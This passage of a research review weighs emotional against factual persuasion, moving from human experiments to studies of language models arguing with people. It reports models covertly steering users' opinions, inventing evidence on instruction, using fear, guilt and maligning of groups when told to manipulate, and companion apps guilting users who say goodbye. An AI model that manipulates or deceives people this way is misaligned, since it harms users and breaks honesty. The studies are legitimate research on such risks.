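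A subtler experiment by Mark Landau, Daniel Sullivan and Jeff Greenberg (2009) used a metaphor about the country rather than about immigrants. Participants first read that airborne bacteria were either dangerous or harmless. They then read a short history of the United States, one version of which described the country as a body going through a "growth spurt". People who read both that bacteria were dangerous and that the country was like a body were more opposed to immigration. The researchers concluded that the metaphor had led people to extend their worry about contamination from the body to the nation. The experiment was small, and its result depends on an interaction between two treatments, a kind of finding that often fails to replicate.

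Cruder metaphors may provoke resistance. In *Animals vs. armies* (2021), Christopher Hart tested texts that described immigrants as animals or as an invading army, and found signs that readers rejected such extreme comparisons. This would fit Gadarian and van der Vort's evidence that disgust rhetoric makes some people angry with the speaker. All these experiments measured opinions shortly after reading, so they provide little evidence about whether repeated exposure changes attitudes permanently, or whether anyone treats immigrants differently as a result.

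### Messages that spread

The most impressive numbers on emotional language come from studies of sharing. In 2001 Chip Heath, Chris Bell and Emily Sternberg gave people more and less disgusting versions of urban legends, including one about a man who finds a dead rat in his drink. In the mildest version he notices it before drinking, and in the worst he has already swallowed a piece. People were more willing to pass on the more disgusting versions, which they could do without believing them.

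The best-known research on political messages concerns *moral-emotional language*, words that carry both moral judgment and emotion, such as "shameful" or "evil". William Brady and colleagues (2017) collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted the words in each that appeared in both a dictionary of moral terms and a dictionary of emotional terms. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets. These increases multiply, so a tweet with three such words would get about 1.73 times (1.2³) as many retweets as an otherwise similar tweet with none.

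The association might not be causal. People who write "shameful" may also have angrier followers or be writing about bigger news. Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn raised this objection in 2021 and compared moral-emotional words with a deliberately absurd predictor of retweets, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. Across several sets of tweets, the model with moral-emotional words did no better than the model with the letter counts. Almost any two variables can correlate significantly in a very large, noisy dataset.

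Brady and Jay Van Bavel replied with a preregistered replication and a meta-analysis covering nearly five million tweets. The association held up on average but was smaller than in the original study, at somewhat more than a tenth per word. This addresses the criticism that the original result was a fluke of one collection of tweets, but the data are still correlational, and combining observational studies cannot remove a bias they share.

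Experiments can. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports a tournament in which researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven treatments suggested by experts, or to a control group that read a literary passage. One treatment tried to induce negative emotions about climate change. It was the best of the eleven at making people willing to share information, with an increase of 12.1%. Two other treatments did best on the remaining attitudes:

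| Outcome | Most effective treatment | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to share information | Inducing negative emotion | 12.1% |
| Belief in climate change | Making it seem closer | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Effort to plant trees | None | None |

In *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, participants could contribute to tree planting by doing a tedious task, searching a screen for particular combinations of numbers. None of the treatments made people do more of it, and several made them do less, possibly because the treatments had already used up some of their patience. Belief and policy support rose only slightly, and mostly among people who weren't sceptical about climate change to begin with. Beliefs that are already strong also have little room to rise, while willingness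 to share may have more.

Outrage can still increase the total number of people a message persuades by bringing it more readers, even if the share of readers persuaded stays the same. The gain may be small, because Brady and colleagues found that tweets with moral-emotional words spread mainly among people on the same political side. If the extra readers already agree, the message does not change their minds, though it may make them more committed. In 2024, Killian McLoughlin and colleagues reported that people are inclined to share outrageous misinformation without reading it first, so some of those who spread a message do not know its argument.

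Any advantage outrage has in spreading a message disappears in a private conversation with a chatbot, because there is no audience to share it. The advantage would return if the user asked the model to write something for publication, such as a post calling the makers of cultured meat evil. Many shares would then be evidence of the post's reach, not of its power to change minds.

### Why people who want to persuade write emotionally

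Emotional appeals seem to have no general advantage over appeals to reason, though people tend to use emotion when they want to persuade. *The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes*, which combines studies from different cultures, found the two about equally effective in individualistic societies.

Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren (2018), in *Persuasion, Emotion, and Language*, measured this habit with a dictionary that scores each adjective separately for how emotional and how extreme it is. "Wonderful" and "perfect" are almost equally positive, but "wonderful" scores 6.98 out of 9 for emotion and "perfect" only 4.72. In the first experiment, people wrote five-star reviews of products such as toasters and novels. Those trying to persuade readers to buy the product averaged 5.48 for emotion, compared with 5.38 for those asked only to describe its good points and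 5.37 for real Amazon reviews. The difference is tiny, and the analysis left out 39% of the new reviews because they either contained no suitable adjectives or included negative ones.

In later experiments, participants listed three to five adjectives, and Rocklage and colleagues promised some of them a dollar for each future participant they persuaded. The bonus raised the average emotion score from 4.71 to 5.06 when people recommended a novel and from 3.84 to 4.45 when they warned others against one. Memorizing an eight-digit number or a complicated pattern of dots at the same time did not change this effect, which suggests that the shift takes little deliberate thought.

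The researchers preregistered a fourth experiment to test whether people would hold back emotion when it seemed unlikely to work. Some of the 781 participants described a restaurant for a group of artists and musicians, and others for a society of scientists and mathematicians. In a separate test, people had overwhelmingly said that rational appeals would work better on the scientists.

| Task | Average emotion score |
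|---|---|
| Describe the restaurant's good points | 3.97 |
| Persuade readers, with no audience named | 4.17 |
| Persuade artists and musicians | 4.26 |
| Persuade scientists and mathematicians | 4.18 |

People writing for the scientists used words as emotional as those used by people who knew nothing about their audience. The effect was again small. The reported test statistic gives a d of about 0.22 for the difference between the first two rows, although the article prints 0.11.

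It is less certain whether the emotional words were a mistake. Rocklage and colleagues did not show the adjectives to any scientists, so their view that emotion may backfire with such readers comes from earlier research. The task also gave participants little chance to adapt, because a list of five adjectives left no room for the reasons someone might well give a mathematician. In the last experiment, 149 people sorted positive words by whether they associated them with persuasion, and were quicker to say yes to the more emotional ones. The researchers take this as evidence of a learned link between persuasion and emotion.

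If people write this way whenever they want to convince someone, the advertisements, speeches, reviews and arguments that language models learn from should show the same pattern. A model trained on such text might then choose more emotional words when a user asks it to persuade, whether or not those words persuade anyone. This is an inference, since Rocklage and colleagues studied only human-written reviews of products, books and restaurants. Later training could also weaken or strengthen this tendency, depending on which answers the developers reward.

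## Facts and feelings in persuasion by language models

Early comparisons gave little sign that language models share people's habit of using emotional words to persuade. Carlos Carrasco-Farré (2024) found that models' arguments had more complex sentences and more moral language than people's, but about the same amount of emotional language. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) noticed a similar contrast in the seven studies they reviewed for *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, where people generally wrote more vividly and personally and models more analytically. But these are observations of how now-outdated models wrote. Researchers have to assign styles at random to find out which one changes minds.

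### Eight instructions for persuading people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* in *Science* in December 2025. Across three experiments, they collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom. In each conversation, one of 19 models argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with the model for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

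The researchers also gave the models one of eight instructions at random. Models given the basic instruction, which was only to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points. The table compares the other seven instructions with the basic one. The last two columns come from the third experiment, which used only the most advanced models of the time. A claim is any statement that a fact-checker could verify.

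| Instruction | What the model had to do | Difference from basic, all experiments | Difference from basic, third experiment | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present new facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
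| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell personal stories | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the user's own moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the user's views before arguing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

The information instruction worked best overall, with an effect of 10.6 points, about 27% larger than that of the basic instruction. But in the first set of conversations, which covered only ten issues, the debate instruction did slightly better. The storytelling instruction did not differ significantly from the basic one in any of the four sets of conversations.

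The choice of strategy mattered much less than whether the model tried to persuade at all, since the basic instruction achieved nearly four-fifths of the best result. Information beat storytelling by 2.3 points, which is a d of about 0.09 if ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. That is slightly less than the average effect of incidental disgust in Landy and Goodwin's meta-analysis.

Storytelling was the closest of the eight strategies to an emotional appeal. It required the model to include "specific, emotional details", while the information strategy required a logical case "rather than using emotional appeals". But the two instructions differed in many other ways. For storytelling, the model also had to ask users about their own experiences, work facts into its stories and end on a hopeful note, so the stories were more likely to evoke sympathy or hope than revulsion. None of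 the eight instructions called for disgust, fear or guilt, and the researchers didn't choose issues that people find disgusting. The result is therefore evidence about stories told by models, but only weak evidence about emotion in general.

The stories may also have been hard to believe. Models were instructed to describe somebody they had recently spoken to online, although the consent form had warned participants that they might be talking to an AI. In older research on vivid messages, case histories often persuaded people more than statistics did, but those were stories that people told about other people. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that strategies such as storytelling might work better for a human persuader, for example because people find AI less empathic.

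The models seem to have followed their instructions. GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the conversations for each strategy, and the strategy a model had been told to use received the highest average score in every case. The researchers caution that one AI was grading others, and that they did not check its grades against human ones.

### Are the claims the cause?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the information instruction worked because it made models supply more claims. Across the eight instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. With only eight instructions, the correlation is very uncertain (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). The researchers also asked participants whether they had learned a lot from the conversation. Average answers correlated even more strongly with persuasion (0.90), although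 people may also say they learned a lot because a conversation changed their mind.

The researchers randomized the instructions, but not the number of claims. A model told to lead with evidence may also write at greater length, sound more authoritative or organize its case better. Any of these could make its messages more persuasive, in which case the number of claims would rise with persuasiveness without causing it.

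Some of the results fit poorly with a simple count. In the third experiment, models with the norms instruction made almost three times as many claims as models with the basic one, yet persuaded slightly less. Differences between models raise the same doubt:

| Model | Instruction | Effect (points) | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Information | 10.4 | 10.9 | 84% |
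| | Any other | 8.5 | 2.9 | 90% |
| GPT-4.5 | Information | 15.5 | 22.3 | 72% |
| | Any other | 10.5 | 8.3 | 82% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Information | 15.4 | 27.8 | 62% |
| | Any other | 11.8 | 9.4 | 78% |
| Grok-3 | Information | 11.8 | 35.3 | 45% |
| | Any other | 9.0 | 13.0 | 73% |

Every model made more claims and persuaded people more when given the information instruction. But Grok-3 made the most claims and was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5, so the content of the claims, or how a model presents them, must matter too.

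The clearest exception is reward modelling. The researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, it picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies. For the open-source Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. Their share would be larger if each claim persuaded more when a model made few of them. Even so, the second model probably also selected for something else, perhaps better facts, clearer explanations or more emotional wording.

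Counting claims also cannot separate the effect of facts from the effect of feelings. A model that made many revolting claims about cultured meat, such as "inspectors found the vat full of bacteria", would score high for information even if it was disgust that persuaded people. The success of the information instruction is therefore evidence that models can persuade people without being told to stir their emotions. It does not show that people felt nothing, or that an emotional version of the same facts would have been less persuasive.

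In 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that conversations with language models shifted people's preferences between election candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. The models relied mostly on facts and evidence, and they became far less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use any. This is more direct evidence that facts matter, but the researchers did not separately vary how emotional the messages were.

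### Persuasion and accuracy

Overall, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of the claims in the *Science* study as accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of claims. But the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. With the information instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about 28 claims in each conversation of a few minutes, and only 62% of them were accurate.

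False claims could have helped to persuade people, or they could have been a side effect of making many claims. To find out, the researchers told one of the Llama models to invent evidence whenever it would be more convincing than the truth. The model was no more persuasive than it was with the ordinary information instruction (a difference of −0.7 points, which could be chance). However, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment hardly tested how a much larger increase would affect persuasion. Better evidence comes from the full set of conditions, where inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

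The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that accuracy fell because a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material. If so, accuracy and persuasion need not always conflict. When the researchers trained the Llama models to imitate successful conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasion stayed about the same.

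### The same arguments in a different form

If persuasion depends mainly on the arguments themselves, presenting them differently should make little difference. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this. GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) or on the role of teachers' political opinions in schools (1,819 participants). Some people read a general message, and others read one written for them personally. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly. With a fourth group, the model used motivational interviewing, a therapy technique that encourages people to find their own reasons to change.

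The researchers checked that the four approaches looked different but made arguments with similar content. All four changed opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly better than the others. This fits the idea that content matters more than delivery. But the experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, and the whole gap between information and storytelling in the *Science* study was close to that size. None of the four approaches was designed to be more emotional than the others.

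The two teams got different results on whether conversation persuades more than a written message. In the *Science* study, talking with GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. The results may differ because a conversation gives a model room for more arguments, and Argyle and colleagues had kept the arguments similar. This is only a guess, since the models and issues also differed.

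### Models against skilled people

Comparing models with human persuaders is another way to find out what makes models persuasive. Across 12 comparisons with 17,422 participants, Hölbling and colleagues found almost no average difference (g = 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09). Their search ended in May 2025, and seven of the comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. Models did relatively better in conversations when the researchers analysed several features together, but they warn that this analysis may have fitted noise because it estimated five differences from only 12 results. They also note that such studies almost never measure the psychological process behind a change of opinion, which would have to include what readers felt.

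Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) made one of these comparisons in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, recruiting 1,242 Americans for a ten-question quiz. Some took the quiz while a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The best quiz-takers and the most successful human persuaders won bonuses. Claude got people to choose its answer more often than the human persuaders did, whether that answer was right or wrong. The questions covered trivia and forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks, so people had little to feel strongly about.

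A later version of the study attributed part of the model's advantage to "maximizers", words such as "completely" that express total conviction. That part of the advantage would come from tone rather than facts. But this explanation did not hold up in a larger set of experiments with newer models, which used fewer maximizers than people did and were still more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports those experiments, which matched models against much stronger opponents. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the political issues and prepared for about eight hours each. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. The study measured how much further each group moved opinion than a chat about something else did. The effect was 4.7 points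 for ordinary online workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers, 7.2 for the winners of a persuasion tournament, 8.3 for the debaters and about 12.9 for the models. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 individual human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the models' average.

All the models in these contests followed the information instruction, so the results can't show how an emotional model would have done. The human persuaders offer a rough comparison. They reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so they may have turned to stories when facts were failing.

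### Slowing the model down

The 2026 experiments included a stricter test of whether quantity matters. The models normally replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. For some participants, Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. This cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and reduced the persuasive effect by 4.2 points. The models were then no more persuasive than debaters who had spent about eight hours studying how the AI had beaten them.

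As the researchers had predicted, participants rated the slower models about 12 points lower on the strength of their arguments and on how much they had taught them, but only about half that much lower on enjoyment and feeling understood. If the models had persuaded people mainly through rapport, those last two ratings should have fallen the most.

Because the researchers assigned the limit at random, this is the best evidence that quantity contributes to persuasion. But the limit changed the length and speed of replies as well as the number of claims, so the effect may not come from the claims alone. A long, instant reply may persuade partly because readers have no time to think of objections. If every claim added the 0.30 points estimated in the *Science* study, removing 25 of them should have reduced persuasion by 7.5 points instead of 4.2. Additional claims probably matter less and less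 once a reader has read a dozen.

The comparison with the debaters also fits the theory poorly. Studying the AI led them to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed models made 12 and were no more persuasive. The debaters apparently persuaded more with each claim, perhaps by choosing better ones or by answering their partner's doubts. Emotional delivery might also have helped them, but nobody tested that.

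Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had made things up. This suggests that a false claim about contamination in a text about cultured meat could persuade as well as a true one, whether or not it disgusted readers.

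### Giving money

Getting people to act may require something other than changing their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. They also report that a model's effect on attitudes does not necessarily predict its effect on behaviour. The evidence about claims comes almost entirely from studies that measure opinions, so it may not apply to votes, petitions or purchases.

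In their last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence. The model's instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve.

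Afterwards, participants rated the other side on seven ways of encouraging donations, including stirring the emotions. The model scored higher than the fundraisers on all seven, so a message built on facts can apparently also stir emotions. The biggest differences were in helping people plan how they would give, leading them from small commitments to larger ones, and explaining what the money would do.

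These ratings cannot show that emotion increased the donations. The researchers did not randomize emotion, and people who had just decided to give may have rated everything about the conversation more highly.

The effects also faded. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on the amount donated.

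### Open and covert persuasion

In nearly all of these experiments, people were paid to discuss a subject with someone who was openly arguing for one side. A chatbot in ordinary use would have fewer opportunities to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

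The covert arguments shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation by 0.36. When the researchers treated one of their questions as an imaginary referendum, these effects corresponded to about 1 and 21 percentage points of the vote. The covert chatbot had little chance to persuade. Even after the researchers changed the home page to encourage conversations about economics, 40% of the people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, their opinions would have shifted by only about 0.06 standard deviations.

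The table puts the main results on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures for basic income are converted from shifts on a five-point scale, and the figure for the meta-analysis is based on an assumed standard deviation of 25 points. Effects are relative to people who had no persuasive conversation or message, unless the row states another comparison.

| Result | Effect (points) | Did the researchers randomize emotion? |
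|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction, 2025 | 8.3 | No |
| Information instruction, 2025 | 10.6 | Only as part of the instruction |
| Information compared with storytelling, 2025 | 2.3 | Only as part of the instructions |
| Similar arguments in four forms (Argyle and colleagues) | 2.5 to 4 | No |
| Models compared with people (Hölbling and colleagues) | about 0.5 | No |
| Elite debaters, 2026 | 8.3 | No |
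| Models, 2026 | 12.9 | No |
| Open conversation about basic income (Velez and colleagues) | about 12 | No |
| Covert arguments about basic income (Velez and colleagues) | about 1 | No |
| Fundraisers, as a share of £1 donated | 6.6 | No |
| Model, as a share of £1 donated | 21.3 | No |

The difference between open and covert persuasion fits the idea that models persuade mainly through the amount of information they supply. The covert chatbot could mention basic income at most once in a conversation, and only in passing, so it could not make dozens of claims. Emotional wording needs much less space. A chatbot answering a question about dinner could call cultured meat "vat-grown flesh" without making an argument. If disgust gives models any advantage over facts, it might therefore appear in brief remarks rather than in long debates. Velez and colleagues did not vary their chatbot's emotional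 tone, so their experiment did not test this possibility.

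## Fear, guilt and vilification in conversations with a model

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, has tested emotional pressure more directly. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) announced the results of nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United States, the United Kingdom and India), with 10,101 participants in total.

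Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then learned more about the subject in one of three ways. About a third chatted with a model that had a covert goal and was explicitly told to use manipulative cues, types of statement that coders count as attempts to bypass reasoning. Another third chatted with a model that also had a covert goal but was not told to manipulate, and was forbidden to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The rest read static cards instead. The cards also favoured one side, so comparing them with the chats shows how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading, not the full effect of persuasion.

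After at least five exchanges, or after the cards, participants gave their view again and had two chances to act on it. In the policy studies, they discussed questions such as whether the US government should stop funding public broadcasters. They could agree to sign a petition and give up part of a bonus of about three dollars to support an advocacy group, which they didn't know was fictitious. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to consult an adviser and whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they compared two invented supplements and could ask to consult a health adviser or spend some of their bonus on a trial.

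The researchers counted two kinds of belief change. People who began neutral or on the persuader's side had "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. People who began on the other side had "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. These thresholds discard a lot of information. For example, someone who moved from 10 to 45 under pressure to support a policy counts as unpersuaded. The percentages below are based on these counts.

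| Outcome | Model told to manipulate | Model given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: agreed to sign petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
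| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Conversation was clearly more effective than the cards at changing beliefs about policy and finance. In the health studies, the model without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. The researchers suggest that safety training may have made the model stilted on medical subjects, and that the health cards, which imitated reviews by ordinary users, may have been unusually convincing.

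The petition result is weaker evidence about action than it looks. Participants saw only a petition that matched their final view, and the researchers counted signatures for the side the model or cards had argued for. A model could therefore get more signatures just by persuading more people, without making any of them more willing to act.

### Did the instruction to manipulate help?

The researchers measured propensity, meaning how often a model uses manipulative cues, by having a separate language model check every reply in the policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies by the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies by the model not told to manipulate. If cues were spread evenly over conversations of five replies, about 84% of people in the first group would have seen at least one, compared with 37% in the second. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations,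 so the true figures are likely lower, but the groups' exposure to cues still differed greatly.

None of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two models. The researchers assigned people to the models at random, so this comparison is better evidence about manipulation than their findings on individual cues. It does not rule out a modest benefit, because the 95% interval for the difference in flipped beliefs runs from about −3 to 10 percentage points. The instruction also produced a mixture of cues, so helpful and harmful ones may have cancelled out.

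Across the three subjects, the model told to manipulate did significantly better on three of the twelve outcomes, which were strengthened beliefs in finance and both kinds of belief change in health. Something other than the emotional cues may explain these results. People in the health studies rated that model's knowledge at 3.32 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.78 for the other model, and also found it more helpful and engaging. The gap in perceived knowledge was smaller in finance (4.21 against 4.06) and almost zero in policy (4.36 against 4.32), where the instruction made no detectable difference. Perhaps the instruction made the model less stilted in conversation on medical subjects. Three subjects are too few to establish this explanation, and people may also credit a model with knowledge because it has persuaded them.

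People noticed the manipulation to some extent. In the policy studies, they rated the model told to manipulate as slightly less balanced than the other model (3.50 against 3.70).

### Which cues went with a change of mind

The researchers coded eight cues:

- appeals to fear, which exaggerate real dangers or invent new ones
- appeals to guilt
- othering and maligning, which attributes bad qualities to an out-group or unfairly blames it
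- inducing doubt in the environment, such as distrust of the news or of other people
- inducing doubt in the user's own perception or memory
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning were the most common cues. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on their environment. No cue had a significant association with petitions or donations. King concludes only that some tactics may be more likely to lead to harmful outcomes, and calls for further research.

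These associations can be statistically significant even when they are very small. Among people who talked to a model about policy, about 1,340 could have strengthened their beliefs and about 1,040 could have flipped. In samples of that size, a correlation of roughly 0.06 is significant, although it accounts for less than half a percent of the variation. Eight cues and four outcomes also give up to 32 correlations, and one or two of those would look significant by chance at the 5% threshold. The researchers corrected for multiple testing when they compared groups, but they describe no correction for the cues.

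A bigger problem is that nobody assigned the cues at random. The model chose when to use them, and it may have turned to guilt when a person was already resisting. Suppose half of the participants are open to persuasion and 70% of them flip, while the other half are resistant and only 30% flip. Guilt has no effect on anyone, but the model uses it on 10% of the open people and 40% of the resistant ones. Then

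flipped after guilt = (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0.3) / 0.25 = 38%

flipped without guilt = (0.45 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.3) / 0.75 = 54%

Guilt would appear to lower the model's success rate by 16 percentage points, a correlation of −0.14, even though it had no effect. Long conversations could create the same false impression. If 10% of replies contain a cue, the chance of seeing at least one is 41% for a person who stops after five replies and 65% for a person who argues for ten.

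There is some evidence that models react to the other side in this way. When the researchers replaced the human participants with language models, cues appeared in 64.5% of replies when the persuading model was instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when it was not. They attribute the increase over conversations with people largely to simulated participants behaving differently from real ones, though simulation also let them give the persuading model more aggressive instructions. When the model only had to help the simulated participant decide, the rate was 1.9%, so having a side to argue for seems to be enough to produce some cues.

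Requests for charity follow a similar pattern. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) used a language model to label the strategies in 1,017 conversations about donating, apparently between pairs of people. When persuaders tried to induce guilt, with lines such as "Don't you want to help stop that?", 32.7% of people donated, compared with 56.0% in the other conversations. The odds of donating (the chance of giving divided by the chance of not giving) were 0.38 times as high when the persuader used guilt. Controlling for how positive and interested the other person seemed raised this ratio to 0.60, which reduced the association by nearly half on the logarithmic scale that such analyses use.

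The remaining half is hard to interpret. If interest was measured imperfectly, controlling for it would not fully account for people's original resistance, so guilt would still look harmful. But if guilt itself made people less interested, controlling for interest would understate its harm. The guilt figures also come from only 104 conversations.

People's behavior in a conversation does predict how much their beliefs shift. In an exploratory analysis of 238 conversations, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports that people who went along with the model shifted more (a correlation of 0.25), while those who rebutted its arguments shifted less (−0.14). People whose messages showed signs of emotion also shifted less (−0.24). These correlations are modest, and the first varied from −0.17 to 0.46 between topics, some of which had fewer than 25 conversations. Cause and effect may also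 be reversed, since someone who finds the arguments convincing has little reason to rebut them.

The positive associations in the DeepMind study have similar weaknesses. A model may malign a group because the user has just complained about it, in which case the user was already receptive. The topic may also explain an association. Doubt about the news media is part of the ordinary case against public broadcasting, and one of the cards arguing for an end to its funding mentioned that fewer Republicans than Democrats trust the public broadcasters NPR and PBS. If opinions on that policy happen to be easy to change, casting doubt will look persuasive even if other arguments changed people's minds.

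The labelling of the cues adds more uncertainty. On clear examples, the model that identified the cues agreed with experts about 95% of the time. On a harder set, mostly replies that an earlier version had flagged, its accuracy against ordinary human labellers was only 57%. In a small sample of the hard cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ordinary people agreed with the experts no better than chance. Random labelling mistakes tend to weaken correlations, so a cue could matter more than it appears to.

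The coding also identifies only what the model wrote, so an appeal to guilt would count the same whether it made readers ashamed or left them unmoved. Participants were asked whether the chatbot was enjoyable, helpful and knowledgeable, but not whether it had made them feel afraid or guilty. Without a manipulation check, the study can't show that readers felt the intended emotion, and neither can the disgust experiments that failed theirs.

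The result for fear therefore does not contradict the research on fear appeals. Those experiments usually assigned messages at random, and most concerned dangers to the reader's own health. DeepMind's coders counted only exaggerated or invented dangers, in debates about topics such as rail investment and the minimum wage. Readers who spot an exaggeration about rail investment have good reason to trust the model less rather than to feel afraid.

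Tests without human participants can give a very different impression. *CogManip* (2026) measures how an AI assistant manipulates a "Human User" who appears to be simulated. Of its 15 strategies, emotional blackmail had one of the strongest correlations with impact on the user (0.81 in absolute value). But each of the 65 data points is an average for one model in one category of scenario, and averaging out the differences between conversations usually makes correlations much larger. A simulated user may also give in to blackmail because that seems to fit the scene, whereas the real people in the DeepMind study had their own views and could ignore the pressure.

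### Guilt when a user says goodbye

Guilt might work better in a relationship than in a debate with a stranger. Companion apps offer chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner, and some of them use emotional pressure when a user tries to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers collected 1,200 replies to farewells, 200 from each of six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. GPT wrote the user's side of each short conversation, and after the chatbot's fourth reply the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now".

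The researchers sorted the manipulative answers into six types, including ones in which the chatbot implied that the user's departure would hurt it, pressed the user with questions, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or carried on as though the user had not said goodbye. They developed these categories from the replies, so the classification depends on their judgement of what counts as manipulation. The apps were responding to simulated users, and real users may receive different answers after months of conversation.

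The researchers also tested in an experiment whether such farewells keep people engaged, and found that guilt did not account for the effects. A chatbot's message can therefore look like an appeal to guilt but influence people in some other way. For example, someone may stay because they are curious about what they would have missed, or answer a string of questions only to be polite.

Emotional pressure might also keep a user replying to a companion chatbot without changing their opinions. But if models persuade mainly by supplying many claims, a longer conversation lets them make more of them. Emotional pressure could therefore help a model persuade indirectly, even if it made no single argument more convincing. The DeepMind study could not have detected much of this effect, because participants had agreed to complete a task of at least five exchanges.

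### Emotional messages that people know an AI wrote

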